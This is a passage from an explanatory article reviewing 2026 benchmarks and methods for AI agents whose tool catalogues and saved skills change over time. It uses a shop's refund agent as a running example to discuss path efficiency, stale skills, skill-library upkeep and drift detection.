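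Tests written by the repairing model helped less than the edge case. Under the typical check, Qwen3-8B released 98 wrong repairs in 456 attempts. Its own tests reduced that to 80, and the edge case reduced it to 24. When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing pieces, the edge case cut the share of wrong programs that were released from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the stronger model, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%, because its few mistakes were harder to catch.

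Suppose that, according to a release note, the shop's refunds now need a reason code for orders older than 60 days instead of 90. A test with a week-old order passes whether or not the repair is right. A test with a 75-day-old order catches code that still uses 90 days, but not code that mistakenly uses 70. Testing orders of 60 and 61 days catches both mistakes.

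## Can agents keep up as a whole catalogue changes?

When only `issue_refund` changes, the shop has one description to correct. In a large company, dozens of teams change their tools in the same month. One team splits a tool in two, another merges three tools into one, and a third adds a faster tool but leaves the old one running. An agent may fail because a tool it relied on is gone. It may also keep using the slower tool, without any error message, and never try the faster one.

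Qiao and colleagues built Δτ-Bench, released in October 2026, to measure both problems. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains, including farm-equipment servicing, medical devices and artist bookings. Each domain has its own database, rules and tools, and language models designed most of these. To make a task, a program chained together functions whose outputs feed one another, and a model wrote a customer request that needed the whole chain. The program kept the task only if every call ran correctly. A typical task takes five calls. The agent must also question a simulated customer, played by DeepSeek-V3.2, who gives details only when asked.

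### Six versions of one catalogue

Qiao and colleagues then changed the tools in five steps, which gave six versions of the catalogue. A change could rename a tool or its parameters, split a tool into several, or merge several into one. A language model wrote each replacement, and automatic tests checked that it produced the same results and database changes as the original. The researchers kept some old tools alongside their replacements and removed others, but every original ability had to remain available. They also deliberately made some descriptions incomplete or outdated.

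| Version | Tools | Added | Removed | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 892 | | | |
| 2 | 841 | 110 | 161 | 176 |
| 3 | 837 | 196 | 200 | 147 |
| 4 | 799 | 125 | 163 | 150 |
| 5 | 858 | 179 | 120 | 155 |
| 6 | 890 | 166 | 134 | 165 |

Each step removes between 15% and 24% of the tools. Liu and colleagues found that published packages lost a similar share over their whole version history, so one step here is more like several releases than a week of updates.

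### A refund in four calls, then two, then five

Suppose a customer wants a refund for a cracked mug but has lost the order number. In version 1 of the shop's catalogue, the refund takes four calls: `find_customer`, `find_order`, `check_refund_rules` and `issue_refund`. Version 2 keeps those tools and adds `find_order_by_email` and `refund_if_allowed`, each of which does the work of two old tools, so the shortest path is two calls. Version 3 removes both new tools and splits `check_refund_rules` in two, so the shortest path becomes five calls.

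Δτ-Bench counts a task as a success if the agent makes every database change that the correct solution makes, even if it also makes others. An agent that refunds the mug and also cancels another order would pass, whereas it would have scored zero on Pysklo and colleagues' test, described earlier.

Path efficiency also takes account of the number of calls:

```
path efficiency = average over all tasks of
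    success (1 or 0)
    × min(calls on the shortest path / calls the agent made, 1)
```

| Version | Shortest path | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 calls | Refunds the mug with the four old tools | 2 / 4 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 calls | Uses the two new tools | 2 / 2 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 5 calls | Finds its way to the refund in eight calls | 5 / 8 = 0.63 |
| 3 | 5 calls | Tries `refund_if_allowed`, gets an error and gives up | 0 |

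Improvement discovery is the same average, but only over tasks whose shortest path is shorter than in the previous version, such as the refund in version 2. Degradation adaptation covers the tasks whose shortest path is longer, such as the refund in version 3. Qiao and colleagues also calculate every measure by cost, using a language model's rating of each call from 1 to 10.

The names of the two metrics suggest more than their formulas measure, because neither formula compares an agent with its own earlier result. An agent that could never issue a refund scores zero on degradation adaptation, although it had no working method to lose. An agent that has never encountered version 2 still gets a score for "adapting" to version 3.

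### What the 42% measures

The table shows six of the nine systems that Qiao and colleagues tested.

| System | Tasks completed | Needed tools found (recall) | Loaded tools that were needed (precision) | Path efficiency | Efficiency of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.3% | 90.4% | 19.9% | 26.9% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.7% | 87.5% | 19.3% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
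| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.3% | 79.0% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 81.1% | 20.2% | 23.1% | 72.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 20.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.0% | 70.0% | 18.2% | 16.9% | 62.5% |

GPT-5.5's completion rate was 10.5 points higher inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than with the benchmark's ordinary agent software. That gain is more than twice GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest model tested. The last column shows how direct the successful runs were. At 63.7%, an agent makes about eight calls for a task that needs five, and at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 40.5% it makes about twelve.

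Qiao and colleagues looked for the cause by giving DeepSeek-V3.2 increasing help. They limited its search to the task's own domain, then supplied every tool the task had used in any version, then supplied only the relevant tools from the current version. Success and path efficiency rose at each step. Supplying only current tools also made successful runs markedly more efficient, so the model had been wasting calls on outdated or overlapping tools. Adding the ideal sequence of calls brought no further improvement.

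That last result helps explain the 42.3%. A model that has the right tools in the right order and still fails is probably filling in arguments wrongly or not getting the necessary details from the customer, and it would do the same in a catalogue that never changed. Five-call tasks are also hard in themselves: an agent that got each call right 85% of the time, independently, would finish only 44% of them. Qiao and colleagues therefore did not separate the difficulty of the tasks from the difficulty of change in their main results. They also did not test the strongest models available in late 2026, so 42.3% is not an upper limit.

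### The same tasks with changed tools

Running the same tasks before and after a change comes closer to measuring the effect of that change. Liu and colleagues did this in MCPEvol-Bench, which has 201 tasks on 123 real MCP servers with 1,272 tools. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the servers' code over several rounds, making one kind of change in each round, such as adding a tool, merging tools or rewording a description. The agents had a fixed set of servers, so the tests did not involve search. DeepSeek's chat model scored how well each agent fulfilled the task, from 1 to 10.

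| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 |

Sonnet's score fell by 14.4%, GPT-5.4's by 13.7% and Opus's by 5.3%. The two weakest models' scores hardly changed, presumably because those models were already failing for other reasons.

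Adding a tool lowered a task's score by 0.96 on average, while removing one lowered it by only 0.13. Merging tools lowered it by 0.90 and rewording a tool's description by 0.81, while trimming parameters raised it slightly. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted city names, and the agent originally got every train in one call. The reworded description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up the codes, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains, though city names would still have worked.

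These agents had no memory of the original servers, so a lower score means that the rewritten tools suited the tasks less well, not that an agent kept to old habits. Liu and colleagues had also written the tasks using the original tools and kept only those that the tools could solve, which favours the original version. The same explanation fits their check on real servers, where GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on 86 tasks with the current versions and 6.63 with older ones. They took this as confirmation that real changes cause the same trouble, but real servers change from old to current, and the score rose in that direction. Either the owners' updates had improved the tools, or the tasks best fit the version for which Liu and colleagues wrote them.

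Adding a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on the rewritten servers from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of what it had lost. The comparison doesn't include a run with the same module on the original servers, where it might have helped just as much.

### When the catalogue only grows

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of rewritten tools by only adding to the catalogue. It uses 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks and releases the 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialist agents in stages, starting with the most commonly needed. Each task enters at the first stage where everything it needs is available, and the agent attempts it again at every later stage. Because everything a task needs stays available and unchanged, only the later additions can lower the score.

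Performance on the earlier tasks fell by 12.1% as tools accumulated, by 13.8% as skills did and by 46.4% as specialist agents did. The last figure is the most worrying for an orchestrator. In that test, the lead agent had no tools of its own and had to hand every step to a specialist that handled one kind of record, such as emails or files, so choosing the wrong specialist did more harm than choosing the wrong tool. The shop has one returns agent and two models to delegate to, so its loss should be much smaller than in a pool of several dozen.

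### How a saved skill becomes a burden

Qiao and colleagues tested whether learning from past runs helps an agent find its way around hundreds of changing tools. They compared four methods that automatically write skills from those runs, all with DeepSeek-V3.2. All four beat an agent with no skills on version 1, but the advantage was inconsistent on later versions. One method, AutoSkill, completed fewer tasks than the agent without skills on versions 3 and 5.

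The clearest failure came on version 3, among the tasks whose shortest path had become longer. AutoSkill and a second method, EvoSkill, scored zero on degradation adaptation, while the agent without skills scored 11.1%. That group of tasks may be small (one perfect run in nine gives 11.1%), so the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Outdated skills could explain the result, though. A skill saved under version 2 of the shop's catalogue tells the agent to call `refund_if_allowed`. When that tool disappears, an agent with the skill starts by following instructions that can't work, while an agent without it searches the catalogue and finds the five-call route.

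A skill that still works can also hold an agent back. The four-call refund succeeds in version 2, so nothing prompts the agent to look for the two-call refund.

Other tests found a similar pattern. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) introduced ProEvolve, a program that generates linked versions of the same simulated service, including 200 versions of an online shop. According to Xu and colleagues, agents given records or summaries from earlier versions made fewer calls but did not complete more tasks, and in several settings completed fewer. ProEvolve's developers suspected that these agents relied on outdated information about which tools existed instead of checking the current list. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Hu and others in which detailed records of past runs hindered agents on new tasks, while abstract procedures transferred more reliably. For the shop, this favours a skill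 that says "check that the order qualifies, then refund it" over one that lists exact calls.

Ke and colleagues found that the methods that best preserved performance on earlier tasks were not necessarily the best at using newly added tools, and some that adapted well lost more performance on earlier tasks.

Heavier optimisation can produce better skills. SkillOpt, which tests each edit on separate tasks before accepting it, performed best of the four methods on every version. It used about 3 million tokens per task to write and revise its skills, two to three times as many as the other methods.

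### Linking each skill to its tools

Qiao and colleagues responded by building STEWARD, a manager that records which tools each skill needs. Its library has three levels, shown here with the shop's refund.

| Level | Example | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning skill | To handle a damaged delivery, find the order, check the rules, then refund | The operations below it |
| Atomic skill | Check that an order qualifies before refunding it | `check_refund_rules`, `issue_refund` |
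| Tool skill | `issue_refund` takes US dollars and needs an order number | `issue_refund` |

When the catalogue changes, STEWARD updates the library in three steps:

1. A language model reads successful runs on the new version and adds or edits atomic and tool skills where the runs contain something new. Planning skills stay as they were.
2. A program marks a skill inactive if any tool it needs has gone. In version 3 of the shop's catalogue, the atomic skill in the table would become inactive, because the owner has split `check_refund_rules`.
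3. The program rebuilds the search index from the active skills only. It keeps the inactive ones in case their tools return.

At the start of a task, STEWARD finds relevant planning skills, drafts a plan, and gives the agent up to eight atomic skills along with the tools they need. It leaves out any tool missing from the current catalogue. If the agent gets stuck, it can ask the manager to investigate. The manager reads definitions and looks for a replacement for a missing tool, but it can't run anything or talk to the customer.

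This protects the agent from skills that name missing tools, but not from a tool that keeps its name and changes its behaviour. If `issue_refund` starts reading `amount` as cents, every skill that uses it stays active, and the instruction to use dollars remains until a run on the new version prompts the model to rewrite it. The first step also needs runs whose outcomes someone has checked. Qiao and colleagues had 1,191 training tasks with known correct results, and the shop would have to build its own set.

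Over the six versions, STEWARD completed 39.0% of tasks on average, against 36.4% for SkillOpt. From version 2 onwards, the four other methods used 1.2 to 5.5 times as many tokens on upkeep as STEWARD. When Qiao and colleagues let the agent search for more skills during a task but not for more tools, its results barely improved. Searching for tools alone raised success by 8.65 points but lowered degradation adaptation by 2.8 points. When the agent could search for both, degradation adaptation was 11.4 points higher than with tool search alone.

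### Freeze, rebuild or update?

Qiao and colleagues also compared three ways of maintaining a skill library as the catalogue changes. Each model began with the same library on version 1. After that, the frozen library stayed the same, the rebuilt library was rebuilt from scratch on each version, and the updated library changed only where new runs showed a change was needed.

| Library | DeepSeek-V3.2: tasks completed | Upkeep tokens per task | GPT-5.5: tasks completed | Upkeep tokens per task |
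|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33.9% | 0 | 39.6% | 0 |
| Rebuilt | 34.6% | 1.27 million | 39.0% | 1.45 million |
| Updated | 36.8% | 0.77 million | 40.8% | 1.01 million |

Rebuilding offers the worst value. It costs the most, yet one model gains only 0.7 points and the other loses 0.6. A likely reason is that a rebuild discards skills for unchanged tools, along with rarer lessons that the new runs happen not to repeat.

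The case for updating is weaker than it looks in the table, at least for GPT-5.5. If each figure averages the 397 test tasks over five versions, chance would typically shift the gap between two of them by about 1.5 points. DeepSeek's 2.9-point gain over the frozen library is probably real, but GPT-5.5's 1.2-point gain could easily be luck. At the illustrative price of $5 per million tokens used earlier, a million tokens of upkeep per task costs about $5. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of tasks without any skills in the main test, so most of its improvement seems to come from having a library and a manager, even if nobody maintains the library. A team using a strong model could reasonably freeze its library and repair individual skills when they break.

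### Finding a stale skill before it fails

That plan depends on noticing which skills have broken. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a program called SkillGuard that does this. It first decides which details a skill relies on, such as web addresses and version numbers, and checks only those. A simple monitor would raise an alarm whenever any web address or version number in the skill changed, even though most such changes don't matter.

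| Text in the shop's refund skill | Does the skill rely on it? | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Send photographs to examplepay.com/claims" | Yes | Alarm |
| "Orders older than 90 days need reason code R4" | Yes | Alarm |
| "Tested in March with version 2.3 of the service" | No | Nothing |

SkillGuard works in four steps:

1. A pattern matcher collects details such as addresses, version numbers, file names and settings.
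2. A language model turns them into records, adds assumptions that the patterns missed, and labels each as something the skill relies on or a passing mention. A skill typically yields 15 to 40 records.
3. A program compares the details that matter with a list of known changes. Without a list, it checks public sources, such as package registries and the web addresses themselves.
4. When a check fails, a language model repairs the skill using the failed record, which gives the outdated value and its place in the text.

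To test this, Fan and colleagues built DriftBench from 49 skills for software engineering. It has 174 controlled changes, which one language model proposed and another checked, and 107 real ones from public package registries and change logs. In another 599 cases, nothing important changed. Of these, 49 are identical copies, 300 differ only in formatting, and 250 have a changed value that the skill doesn't rely on. People checked a fifth of the 880 pairs and corrected 14, but no correction switched a label between "broken" and "fine".

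SkillGuard raised no false alarms in the 599 cases, whereas plain checks on every value had a false-alarm rate of 40%. The 250 cases with changed values are the most informative, since no sensible monitor should react to a copy. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 250 cases is still consistent with a true rate of about 1%.

It missed many real changes, though. How many depended on the language model that extracted the records.

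| Model extracting the records | Known changes detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 76% | 62% to 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 55% to 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 44% to 70% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54% | 40% to 69% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 17% to 32% |

With Qwen3.6-Plus, SkillGuard caught every changed web address and version number, but only 60% to 67% of withdrawn features and changes to settings and data formats.

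Fan and colleagues also ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills with no list of known changes. They had judged each skill in advance and found something out of date in 22 of them. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of those 22 (55%). The other two counted as false alarms. On a second look, those two were also out of date, but Fan and colleagues kept the original count.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how many skills are stale. If 20 of the shop's 200 skills were stale, SkillGuard, at its rates from the live test, would flag 11 of them and, at worst, about 13 of the 180 good ones. Plain checks, at their rates on DriftBench, would find 6 stale skills and raise 72 false alarms. The shop's programmers would stop reading the alarms after a few weeks.

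Locating the fault also makes repair easier. When Fan and colleagues told a language model only that a skill was stale, it repaired 10% of stale skills in one attempt. A plain description of the change raised this to 60%, and SkillGuard's record raised it to 78%. The gap between 60% and 78% could be chance, so the main lesson is to tell the model what changed. None of the three cases with a new login method was repaired, because that change requires new steps and SkillGuard is best at replacing one value with another.

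The live check would miss the payment company's switch to cents because the change appears in no public source, so the shop would still need its nightly test refund.

### Keeping descriptions current

Tool descriptions need the same upkeep as skills. *Beyond Static Toolsets* (Wu, Meij and Yilmaz, 2026) proposes continual documentation adaptation, in which the agent revises tool descriptions as owners add, change or withdraw tools. The agent's weights do not change. According to the method's code page (Bingo-W, *ContDa*), the method, ContDa, uses relations between tools to decide what to try and takes the descriptions' ambiguity into account when adjusting them.

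Relations between tools matter because a change to one tool can make another tool's description inadequate. Once the shop added `issue_store_credit`, for example, the description of `issue_refund` needed a sentence about when to prefer store credit. A program that rewrites a tool's description only when that tool changes would never add that sentence. Related tools are also worth trying together, since a trial of `issue_refund` needs an order number from `find_order`.

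Chen and colleagues used a narrower version of this idea by training a model to correct outdated descriptions in its own context. Other agents benefit only if a program saves its corrections where they will read them, but then any mistaken corrections reach them too.

New text therefore needs a trial before it goes to every agent. The shop can make that trial easier by storing a test call beside each factual sentence in a description, such as the test refund for "`amount` is in US dollars". When a test fails, the program can then rewrite only the sentence it covers.
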